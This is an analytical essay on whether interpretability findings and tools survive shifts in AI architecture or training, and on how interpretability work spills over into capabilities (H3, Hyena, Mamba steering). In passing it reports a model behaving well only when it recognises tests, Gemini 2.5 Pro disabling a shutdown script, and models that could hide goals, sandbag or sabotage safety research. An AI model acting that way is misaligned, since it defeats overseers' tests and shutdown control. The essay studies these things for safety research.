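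One reply is that any system that learns by gradient descent on rich data may still form sparse, readable features, for the same reasons that different architectures might. AlphaZero provides some evidence. It learned chess by playing against itself, with planning and without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that simple probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. But chess is a narrow domain, and the researchers were looking for concepts people had already named.

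The reply also assumes that the system is trained by gradient descent. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to depend on a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, so it's hard to say whether such a system would have activations that an SAE could use. If it did, SAEs might well transfer as a method, even if almost no findings about language models carried over. Researchers would also want to find things that matter less in a language model, such as where the system stores its estimate of how rewarding a plan will be.

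### Architecture or training

So far, new architectures have disrupted interpretability methods more than changes in training have. Researchers had to rebuild some of their tools for Mamba, and latent reasoning can leave monitors with no text to read. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have not broken any tool that badly.

A new training paradigm looks more likely than a new architecture to invalidate interpretability findings, because what a network learns seems to depend heavily on what it is trained to predict or achieve. When the training data stayed the same, a transformer's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched a retrained transformer's. Fu and colleagues found that changing the data could remove usable number features even when the architecture stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of diffusion models provides tentative evidence that the training loss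 matters more than the design.

That judgement is tentative. The reassuring results on reinforcement learning come mostly from maths, in open models with at most 32 billion parameters, all of which had already learned from text. They are weak evidence about a system that learns from reward from the beginning. A better test would train a transformer and a recurrent model in the same rich environment, each once by prediction and once by reward, and compare the features of the four resulting models.

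## How much safety value is lost when knowledge does not transfer

If a new training paradigm made most findings about today's models obsolete, some of the work behind those findings would have done little for safety. People who doubt the value of interpretability for this reason can put their argument in four steps:

1. Interpretability reduces risk mainly when people apply it to the most dangerous systems.
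2. Developers may build or train those systems differently from today's models.
3. Knowledge of today's models would then not apply to them.
4. So researchers are wasting part of the effort they put into today's models.

The first premise describes a common hope. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looks forward to a "brain scan" that would very probably catch a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists auditing a model before release first among the ways Olah thinks interpretability could help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Such a scan is much more valuable on a system that could cause a catastrophe than on one that couldn't.

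Interpretability can lose safety value after an architecture change even if some knowledge transfers. A scan of a model's internals has to be reliable, and much of its reliability comes from things that don't carry over easily, such as probes fitted to one model and feature labels that researchers have checked against that model's behaviour. The general finding that networks use superposition might well still hold, but nobody could use it alone to decide that a model is safe to release. Old tools could even give false reassurance if they ran on the new system without error messages. Time spent on interpretability could also have gone to measures that depend less on how AI works inside, such as restricting what an AI system can access.

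How much they waste depends on how far each premise is true. Let $d$ be the share of interpretability's safety value that comes from applying it to the most dangerous systems, $p$ the probability that those systems are of a new kind, and $t$ the share of that value that would survive the change. The expected loss, as a share of the total, is then

$$L = d \cdot p \cdot (1 - t)$$

With $d = 0.9$, $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.2$, the loss is 36%. If $d$ falls to 0.5 and $t$ rises to 0.6, the loss is only 10%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures are illustrative, but they show that the loss can be small even if every premise of the argument is partly true.

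### Whether the value lies only in the most dangerous systems

Today's models may matter even if a different kind of AI replaces them, because they will probably help to build it. Tim Hua makes this case in an early 2026 LessWrong post, *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first…*. He asks whether research on making large language models (LLMs) pursue the goals people intend would still reduce existential risk (x-risk) if the first AI capable of taking over were not an LLM.

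He calls the benefit that comes through today's models "indirect transfer". If language models do much of the work on their successors, a model with hidden goals could sabotage safety research or steer the successors towards those goals. Even a model with no hidden goals could do damage by putting little effort into work that people can't easily check, or by claiming success too confidently. Language models that people had good reason to trust could also monitor the new systems. Interpretability is one way to find out whether a model deserves that trust.

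Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate the value of studying a current model. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector might also have carried something related to misbehaviour, which would have inflated the figure. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but thinks researchers should check for it. Either way, the work improved an audit of a model before its release, and that benefit remains whatever architecture later models use.

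In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads that team, gave other reasons to study current models. For example, researchers who can see why a model gives a bad answer learn more from each alignment experiment.

It is less clear how far trust in one generation of AI helps with the next. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that being confident in an early system could make people more confident in its successor, then added, "Or maybe not." A trustworthy monitor still has to understand the system it monitors, and it may find little it can read if that system reasons in vectors rather than text. A trustworthy assistant could also help developers build an unsafe successor sooner. Byrnes, who expects a shift to brain-like AI, thinks AI-assisted alignment research is unlikely to work. I think indirect value is a good reason to put $d$ well below 1,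 but that reason is weakest in the scenario Byrnes describes, where the new system has little in common with the models meant to oversee it.

### How different the dangerous systems would be

Hua defines a language-model AI by how it is trained. It first learns from large amounts of data about the world and then goes through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, using gradient descent throughout. On this definition, Mamba and LLaDA are ordinary language models. His alternatives include:

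- a system that gains most of its abilities by updating a memory bank instead of its parameters
- a hybrid that gets much of its ability from a symbolic system
- an AI that learns to act before it has learned much about the world
- a group of AIs that is far more powerful than any of its members
- an AI whose weights and modules another AI adjusts deliberately, for example to teach it law

Most of these would be bigger changes than the ones researchers have tested their tools on, so the good results with Mamba are only weak evidence about them. Some of the alternatives could still contain ordinary language models. But researchers might understand each member of a powerful group of AIs fairly well and still not know what the group would do.

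Researchers disagree about how likely such a change is. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes says he expects and fears that reinforcement learning, which he calls a backwater today, will become more important. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* points to research on models that keep updating their weights as they run, which its author thinks the safety community has largely ignored. Google DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, the first ones will probably be fairly similar to current language models.

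The second premise also leaves out the possibility of gradual change. An architecture with a residual stream can easily take new kinds of layers, so developers could add some and, if they work, slowly phase out the old ones. Hybrid models are already a step in that direction. If that continues, researchers would always have a partly familiar system to work on and could repair their tools as it changes. The argument is much stronger if something like Byrnes's brain-like AI suddenly replaces current architectures.

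### Rerunning the work on a new system

Hua disputes the third premise, arguing that a lot of research would be directly useful on the new systems, more than he had expected. Purely behavioural tests would need no changes. He expects interpretability methods such as SAEs to keep working, because any general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. Researchers could then study the few active parts and ignore the rest. If different AIs also learn similar representations, researchers might be able to translate the new system's features into a language model's and use their existing tools on the translation.

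Some of the engineering should carry over too. The usual SAE penalty makes features look weaker than they are, because training can lower the penalty by shrinking every feature's strength. JumpReLU, a variant that switches a feature on only above a threshold, reduces this problem. It is also common for a general feature such as "animal" to stop firing on dogs because a separate "dog" feature already covers them. Matryoshka SAEs address this by making small parts of the dictionary work without the rest. Hua thinks researchers may need something like both solutions for other kinds of AI, and knowing about the problems in advance would save them time.

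Hua sees no principled reason to expect steering to transfer. The experiments are more encouraging, since steering has already worked on recurrent and diffusion models, though his definition counts all of these as language models.

Hua argues more broadly that a good paper contributes a question and an experimental design as well as an answer. If the answer no longer holds, researchers can run the experiment again, and Hua expects AI coding assistants to do most of that work. One of his examples is an auditing game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, some with the help of interpretability tools. In another of Hua's examples, researchers let a model learn to cheat on its training tasks and watch how its behaviour changes elsewhere. They might be able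 to give a new kind of AI exactly the same tasks.

This assumes that people can train the new AI to do specific things, and that it is at least as powerful as today's models but not wildly superhuman. A rerun also doesn't recover everything. It can give researchers a new steering vector in an afternoon, but they still have to learn when that vector has side effects.

Hua himself discusses several counterarguments. Some research depends on particular features of language models, and he considers work on written chains of thought the clearest case. New systems might also be better at recognizing tests or pretending to be aligned, which would make any experiment on them harder to interpret. The most serious problem, in his view, is that these systems might generalize differently.

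For example, suppose a personality test reliably identifies sycophantic language models, which tell users what they want to hear. The test would still produce a score for a new kind of AI, but the score might not predict how that system treats its users. Auditing games have a similar weakness. The hidden goal that researchers train into a model may already differ from one that would develop by accident, and the difference could be larger or smaller in a new kind of AI.

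Anthropic researchers found that steps to reduce cheating in training also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee wrote that this should make everyone more hopeful about alignment, but *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) is less optimistic. These behaviors may be linked because language models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat often misbehave in other ways. An AI that had learned from reward alone might show no such link. Repeating the experiment on such an AI would then reveal that the link was missing, but it wouldn't provide a replacement for the safety method that relied on it.

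Hua hopes that systems trained on the same world will end up with similar representations and generalize in similar ways. But systems that share representations may still behave differently. Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone changed which features responded most to harmful requests, and a new training paradigm could presumably change more.

So the third premise is wrong about most methods and experimental designs but may well be right about the evidence researchers use to interpret their results. Hua also leaves open whether more people should work on language models, because he doesn't compare this work with the alternatives. That comparison matters because research that keeps some of its value after a shift can still be a worse use of time than research that keeps all of it.

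### What three research strategies stake on continuity

Ambitious reverse engineering aims to understand neural networks completely. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), partly because he expects AGI to look very different from current models. He compares shallow safety methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. Someone who doesn't understand why the software broke has no idea when it will break again and a poorer sense of which changes would be a problem.

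Gao thinks the field is making good progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small transformer completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, but their circuit included over two dozen whole attention heads and left out the feed-forward layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, each of which is a small fraction of a head, but they have to train special models from scratch to do it. Gao also says that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers can think of.

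A shift in architecture would make many individual circuits obsolete, and these are a large part of what ambitious interpretability has produced so far. General principles would survive, but researchers don't have many yet. Ambitious work would therefore lose much more from a shift that came before it succeeded than from one that came after. One commenter on Gao's post thought full human understanding of an AI was unattainable, but still considered many of these research directions more likely to generalize to very different systems.

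Nanda once shared the ambitious goal but now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. His team has instead adopted a pragmatic approach. Researchers start from something they want to achieve with future AI, such as stopping it from behaving differently in tests. They then choose a measurable task on a current model that should track progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first.

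Nanda's team changed its approach partly because it had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Practical tasks were more informative. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that SAEs were good for coming up with unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. That lesson might well hold for other architectures. The team thinks its contributions to safety are mostly methodological, because current models are still far from the ones it worries about.

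Pragmatic research needs today's models to be reasonable stand-ins for future ones. After a change in architecture, researchers would still have their skills and the habit of comparing complicated methods with simple ones, but they would have to work out again which tasks were good stand-ins. They could also lose some of their simplest methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought. One team used this method to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The chain of thought showed confusion about whether finishing the model's maths problems took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They might have reached the same answer without written reasoning, but probably not as quickly.

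Google DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in models that reason in vectors extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively because nobody knows what such models will look like. Waiting avoids wasted work but leaves researchers less prepared if these models arrive suddenly. The team accepts that anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different from today's models should be less enthusiastic about its approach and about nearly all other experimental safety work. It suggests they study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition.

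In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that people should prepare for "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of this was above 10%. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as architecture and optimizer, so he saw no need to wait until those were known. He thought that even if AGI did require a new idea, it would probably still use many of the same techniques and share some of the same problems.

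Christiano also put a limit on the cost of guessing wrong. Suppose alignment would need a completely different approach for each possible design, and researchers work only on the most likely one, which has probability $q$. On average, a share $q$ of their work goes to the right design. Knowing the design in advance could therefore speed them up by at most

$$\frac{1}{q}$$

They would go at most twice as fast if $q$ is 50%, but the limit rises to ten times as fast if $q$ is 10%, which is much less reassuring. The calculation also treats work as equally useful whenever researchers do it, so it leaves out the danger of being unprepared when a system arrives.

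Christiano wrote this a year before the first transformer, so his strategy has already outlasted one major change of architecture. It relies on few assumptions about future AI, mainly that it will keep learning from data or reward in roughly the ways people already know. But the strategy could be this general partly because nobody yet knew how to write code for its proposals. Interpretability tools are tied more closely to particular models because they run on those models.

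*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* compares prosaic alignment to the first stretch of a railway. Fowler agrees that someone should do this work, but worries that without a general theory, the first generation of aligned models might be a poor basis for aligning the next.

### The gap after a shift

Even if researchers can redo most of their work for a new architecture, developers may release the new system before the researchers finish. The best precedent is the move from image networks to language models. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers developed the basic mathematics and software for language models in 2021 and found copying mechanisms almost immediately. But superposition held up progress until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In April 2025, Amodei wrote that a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts in a network or trace its thoughts. The move therefore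 took about three or four years to produce such results.

That is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Researchers already knew about superposition from image networks, so the new architecture didn't cause the whole delay. Work on recurrent models went much faster. Mamba appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2024 researchers had steered it, edited facts stored in it and trained sparse autoencoders on it. However, they worked with small models that resembled transformers in important ways, and they did not produce a scan that could clear a model for release.

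No scan can reliably diagnose problems in transformers yet either, so at present a change of architecture would mostly delay one. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A change of architecture would make it harder for interpretability to be ready in time, because it would set back interpretability without necessarily slowing down AI. Amodei suggests that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before advancing AI further.

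The harm from a gap can depend on how quickly a new kind of AI becomes dangerous, as well as on how much work is lost. If the AI stays weak for several years, researchers can practise on it while mistakes still do little harm. But even a fast, inexpensive repeat of the lost work could come too late if the AI becomes dangerous within a few months. Byrnes is concerned about this second case, and wants safety tests and containment methods to be ready before the new paradigm looks relevant at all.

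Until researchers learned to interpret the new architecture, developers would have to rely on behavioural tests and on limits to what the system could do, since neither requires knowledge of its internals. But Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in behavioural tests, and Anthropic's researchers had to change the model's activations to get a more realistic figure.

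## How interpretability findings spill over into AI capabilities

Engineers who understand a network better can often make it more powerful or cheaper to run, and more powerful AI isn't automatically safer. Researchers call this effect capability spillover. Losing interpretability findings when the architecture changes is less harmful if some of those findings were doing harm in this way. The spillover might fade along with the findings' safety value, since a finding that is false of a new architecture seems unlikely to help anyone improve it.

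Interpretability findings can improve AI capabilities in several ways. They can reveal a weakness for engineers to fix, suggest a new design by showing what one kind of model does that another can't, or improve training. In retrieval-aware distillation, for example, researchers find the attention heads that are best at looking up information in a transformer and keep them in an otherwise recurrent copy of the model.

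### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case began with the induction circuit. In 2022, state-space models (the recurrent family that Mamba later joined) predicted text much worse than transformers did. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this was a fault in the models or a result of less tuning, and tested them on two toy tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a string of letters, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer 2, the number that followed the first "a".

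They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that variants of them account for most of a transformer's in-context learning. If that was right, a model that failed the tasks would probably also be bad at language. The table gives their results for two-layer models on the toy tasks and for models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Induction | Recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
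|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

From the failures of the two older designs, Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different points in the text. They built H3 to have both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes three signals from its input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and then combines them as

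$$y = Q \odot \mathrm{Diag}\bigl(\mathrm{Shift}(K) \odot V\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Shift is a small recurrent memory that moves its contents along by one place per token, and Diag is a memory that can hold something for the whole text. In the recall example, when the model reaches "2", Shift still contains a trace of "a". The first multiplication lets the value through because the previous token was "a", and Diag stores it. When "a" comes up again at the end, the multiplication by $Q$ lets the 2 back out.

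H3's mechanism closely resembles the induction circuit. Shift copies information from the previous token, as the circuit's early head does, and $Q$ does the later head's matching. A transformer has to learn these steps in training, whereas H3 has operations for them built in.

Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this. The associative recall task comes from a 2016 paper on neural memory, which Fu and colleagues cite. The multiplications came from linear attention, a variant of ordinary attention that needs less compute. Interpretability research supplied the induction task and, more importantly, a reason to think that such simple tasks mattered for language.

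Scores on the toy tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but predicted real text slightly better. H3, the layer designed around induction, improved on both by 3 to 4 points of perplexity. But only the hybrids, which mix in attention, beat the transformer, and a hybrid with an older layer did nearly as well as one with H3 (19.8 against 19.6). In the hybrids, which are the versions people would want to use, most of the gain seems to have come from attention, and H3 added little.

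### Hyena, Mamba and the question of credit

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) then drew on interpretability in two ways in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They cited evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity when it processes language, which suggested that a replacement could use less compute. They also tested designs on toy tasks, as interpretability researchers had, and added counting, arithmetic and harder versions of recall. They used the results to identify three properties of attention worth keeping: what it computes depends on the input, it needs no extra parameters for longer texts, and it can connect any two positions.

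A Hyena layer gets these properties by alternating two cheap operations:

$$z^{1} = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t$$

Here $v$ and each $x^n$ are signals computed from the input, and $h^n * z^n$ is a convolution as long as the text, which mixes in information from every earlier position. Multiplying by $x^n$ then makes the result depend on the current token. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length.

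On a recall task with 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%, so passing the easy version of the task was weaker evidence of recall ability than it had seemed. At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with nearly 20% less training computation. Hyena saves computation by not computing attention's table of matches between positions, so any equally good replacement that needs little computation would have produced the same saving. The toy tasks offered a quick way to find such a replacement. Poli and colleagues were surprised to find that the ranking of designs on these tasks matched their ranking on real text from the Pile. Designers who can trust such a ranking can reject bad designs without a full training run.

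Neither H3 nor Hyena became a leading language model, but this line of research continued. Gu and Dao adapted Mamba's basic block from H3 and tested Mamba on an induction task. Companies have since released hybrid models with Mamba layers, such as Granite 4.0.

After reading the Mamba paper in 2024, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete side effects on capabilities. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long studied how models do on toy tasks and the Mamba paper didn't use the induction score or the repeated random sequences from Olsson and colleagues' work. He and Neel Nanda had earlier argued that such designs were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. By then that argument felt "substantially weaker" to him, and the hybrids released since support his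 change of mind.

Chan framed the question of credit in terms of the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Suppose $n$ contributors could join a project in any order, and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ achieves. Contributor $i$ gets the average difference that joining makes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(\text{earlier arrivals and } i) - v(\text{earlier arrivals})\bigr]$$

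Suppose an advance needs some mathematics and a good test task. If only interpretability research could supply the task, the mathematics and interpretability each get half the credit. If older research could have supplied an equally good task, the mathematics gets two thirds, and interpretability and the older research get one sixth each. H3 is closer to the second case because the associative recall task already existed. But that task had existed for six years before anyone built H3, so interpretability research probably deserves some extra credit for pointing out that it mattered.

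The H3 case also shows that spillover can cross architectures. Olsson and colleagues studied a circuit made of attention heads, and designers then used a description of what the circuit achieves to build models without attention heads. H3's Shift is in effect a short convolution, and Mamba has one in much the same place. That convolution later made it harder for researchers to cut the links between Mamba's tokens. Research on transformers therefore helped, in a small way, to create a model on which some of the findings about transformers no longer held.

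### Weaknesses that researchers found and fixed

Potts (2025) presents such cases as a merit of interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, partly to answer people who think the field hasn't improved any models. He first cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method for attributing a network's output to its input to find a record-setting image classifier. He also cites H3 and a related model called Based, better steering of language models, and register tokens, which are blank tokens that give an image transformer somewhere to store intermediate results.

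Potts also credits studies of attention sinks. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first token of the text. If a program deletes the oldest tokens from a long conversation to save memory, it deletes this sink too. The weight then shifts to tokens that carry real information, and the model's output deteriorates sharply. Keeping the first few tokens fixes the problem with almost no extra memory or computation.

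Gated attention deals with the cause of the sink by multiplying a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$y_i = g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights, $v_j$ the values and $g_i$ a gate computed from the current token. When a head has no useful output, its gate can now be close to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. Alibaba's Qwen team has used such gates in released models.

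Interpretability deserves most of the credit for keeping the first tokens, because researchers had to look at where the model's attention was going to see why it failed. It probably deserves less credit for gated attention, since gates have been standard in recurrent networks since the 1990s and designers might well have tried one on attention anyway. Whether any of this counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition, but a narrower definition might require working out a circuit, which nobody needed to do to notice an attention sink.

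In 2026, Mohan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to use interpretability to improve performance. They looked for places in Mamba-130M where information was being squeezed through too few parameters. Removing layer 20 changed the model's predictions about 800 times as much as removing either neighbouring layer. They divided that layer's activations into 768 parts, kept the 668 that varied most with Mamba's update setting $\Delta$, and switched each one off in turn. Then, while the model ran, they multiplied the 435 most important parts by five and another 155 by two.

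They tuned these numbers once per model on general text. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, including question answering and instruction following, scores rose by an average of 8.27% without retraining. One of the models was Hyena, whose design was partly influenced by interpretability research, and interpretability now improved its performance too.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba but a largest gain of 17.5%, so the two must be on different scales. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but in a separate comparison of layers, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5%. Steering other layers or randomly chosen parts in that comparison made the model worse, so the choice of target evidently mattered, but it is less clear that steering the right target improved the model.

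Mohan and colleagues then redesigned the model as Stable-Mamba, with several memories that work at different speeds, a little sparse attention, new gates and four other changes, which together add only 256 parameters. Trained from scratch at 130 million parameters, Stable-Mamba averaged 81.7% on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, compared with 72.6% for Mamba. On the Long Range Arena, another long-text test, it scored 68% to Mamba's 52%. But the texts were short by current standards, at 1,000 tokens for RULER and 100 for the Long Range Arena.

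Interpretability's contribution is clearer in the steering than in the redesign. The steering multiplies 435 particular parts of layer 20 by five, which hardly anyone would have tried without first studying the layer. The redesign, Stable-Mamba, combines seven changes that the team lacked the resources to test separately. One of them, adding attention, could account for much of the gain, and designers were already adding attention to recurrent models without knowing anything about layer 20.

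### Whether researchers should publish

In April 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, set out their views on publishing, partly because H3 had worried some AI safety people on Twitter, as Chan recalls in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. They saw no general answer and thought the decision should depend on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. They advised researchers to publish widely if a result has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise to share it first with a small circle of people they trust.

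Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against assuming that publishing is safe because past papers did no harm. A few publishing decisions probably account for most of the impact, so five harmless papers on minor topics are little evidence that a paper on a major topic will be harmless. And if better tools help both alignment and capabilities, there may have been few spillovers so far only because the tools are still weak.

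Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this last thought further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research, and in 2023 he thought that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI and that secrecy would hold back a field that needed to grow. But he expected that before the field understood AI well enough to help substantially with safety, it would find major capability improvements. He argued that researchers should stop publishing before then and share their results only within a network of people across organisations who promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. He considered it far more urgent to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

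One commenter replied that much of interpretability is software, rather than the series of insights Soares was picturing. Tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things, which can't happen if a tool is kept secret. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who trained a model could also look inside it easily, and did. This argument seems right for tools such as SAE libraries, but it is a weaker defence of publishing a finding like the induction circuit, which a small group could have checked.

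A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried instead that unfocused research helps capabilities more than alignment. The commenter argued that improving capabilities is easier and far more people work on it, so most of what researchers learn by exploring models in general will be useful for capabilities. As examples, they compared Anthropic's broad study of transformer circuits, which capabilities papers kept citing, with the narrower work that had produced steering vectors. They recommended studying models' values directly and expected a general solution to superposition to do net harm, at least if AGI was still far off.

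Another reader pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow from capabilities being easier. If there are already many ways to make progress, one more may add very little, while a single workable idea could be a huge help where there are hardly any. A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. If each idea has a chance $p$ of solving a problem and people already have $n$ ideas, one more raises the chance of success by

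$$p\,(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, a new idea raises the chance of solving a problem by about 1.2 percentage points if there are already 20 others, but by 8.1 points if there are only two. The same finding could then be worth nearly seven times as much to alignment as to capabilities, even though it is equally likely to work for both. However, the calculation assumes people solve each problem once, whereas a model's capabilities can always improve. H3 and Hyena also show that a new idea can be useful to a crowded field.

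The main evidence for the other side was the past record. In his comment, Chan wrote that other authors had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew none of these had led to real progress in capabilities, let alone progress that lasted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. He admitted that each case provides little evidence because so few advances last, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect. His later reading of the Mamba paper shows how quickly one case can change this assessment.

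Nanda has argued that interpretability is still far from dangerous and that a thriving academic field is worth some spillover. He thinks barriers to sharing would badly harm such a field. He also sees a gain whenever capabilities researchers switch to interpretability, because their other work would probably have been worse for alignment. He has told newcomers to worry less, since a first project is very unlikely to have much effect in either direction. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) suspected that interpretability may even have been less popular with funders because it had not yet been useful for capabilities. The commenter thought it attracted researchers because they can make steady progress on well-defined problems.

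The record of spillover is slight so far, but that may change. A reader of Soares's post doubted spillover because most progress seemed to come from changing a model and seeing whether it got better. But trial and error becomes expensive when each trial means training a very large model, so developers may look harder for insights into what to try. Hyena's toy tasks are an early example of this.

People on both sides also have some reason to overstate interpretability's influence. Potts lists H3 as an achievement and the worriers cite it as a warning, but interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit for it, which weakens both arguments. Potts wants more such improvements because they would win over sceptical colleagues, and he suggests that the field diversify away from AI safety. He also writes that he still can't point to a success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became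 extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no study of its internals helped to fix it. Potts wrote before Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector in their audit of Sonnet 4.5, which is at least a partial success. But if he was right about the record up to then, interpretability had made more contributions to capabilities than to safety.

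### Whether limited transfer limits spillover

Findings about transformers can help strengthen the next architecture even when they don't hold for it, and H3 is a clear example. The induction finding didn't hold for older state-space models, which couldn't do the task. It was useful because of that failure, which showed H3's designers what the older models were missing.

The insight that transferred was that a good language model needs to look up what followed a token earlier in the text. This requirement comes from language rather than from attention, so it applies to any architecture. Many of the most general results in interpretability could transfer in the same way. For example, a full account of how a transformer reasons would also list what a rival design has to be able to do.

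The argument is much stronger for detailed findings. Keeping the first few tokens of a conversation helps only models whose attention creates a sink there, so the trick wouldn't help a model without attention. The steering targets in layer 20 are specific to one Mamba model. Mohan and colleagues had to search for targets again in each of the other models, and retraining would probably have changed the targets even if the architecture stayed the same.

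But they could search again, because the method transferred. Part of it relied on the hidden attention that earlier researchers had worked out for Mamba. Most interpretability methods have carried over to new architectures reasonably well, and a method that finds an unsafe tendency in a new model may also find a bottleneck that limits its performance. Limited transfer therefore protects against spillover mainly when both the methods and the findings fail to transfer.

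Capabilities research can also benefit from findings that transfer too poorly to be useful in a safety audit. A designer can take a partly correct idea from transformers, train a small model, and keep the idea only if the model improves. This test takes little compute, and it works even if the idea is wrong about why the model improved. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release has no such test, which is often why they wanted to look inside the system.

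An improvement that works only on transformers could still bring the next architecture sooner, because developers already use language models to write code and do research, and cheaper or better models could speed up that work. For the cases so far, this effect is probably tiny. None of them made a leading model much stronger on its own, and many improvements of this kind stop helping once models get larger. That loss of benefit at scale also limits spillover, but it would occur even if the architecture never changed.

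## Whether the two effects cancel, and how timelines change the answer

A change of architecture can remove part of the safety benefit of interpretability research and part of the harm the research does by speeding up AI capabilities. Whether these two losses cancel out depends on how much of each effect survives a change and on how many changes come before the systems that matter.

### A model of net value

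Suppose everything researchers learned from a project would carry over to the first systems that could cause a catastrophe. Call the project's safety benefit in that case $S$ and its spillover harm $C$. Let $q$ be the chance that those systems keep today's design. If the design changes, a share $a$ of the benefit survives, along with a share $b$ of the harm. The expected net value is then

$$V = S\,[q + (1-q)a] - C\,[q + (1-q)b]$$

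This model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the five inputs and the units of $S$ and $C$ are arbitrary. $S$ includes the indirect benefit of having trustworthy language models help build their successors. Much of that benefit would remain after a shift, so it raises $a$.

If benefit and harm survive equally well, so that $a = b$, the formula becomes

$$V = (S - C)\,[q + (1-q)a]$$

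The bracket can't be negative, so transfer changes the size of the net value but not its sign. With $S = 10$, $C = 6$, $a = b = 0.2$ and $q = 0.2$, the net value falls from 4 to 1.44. Poor transfer therefore can't justify a project that does more harm than good or make a good project harmful, though it might make another project a better use of time.

The sign can change only if $a$ and $b$ differ. Suppose $a$ is still 0.2 but $b$ is 0.7:

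| Chance that the design stays the same | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
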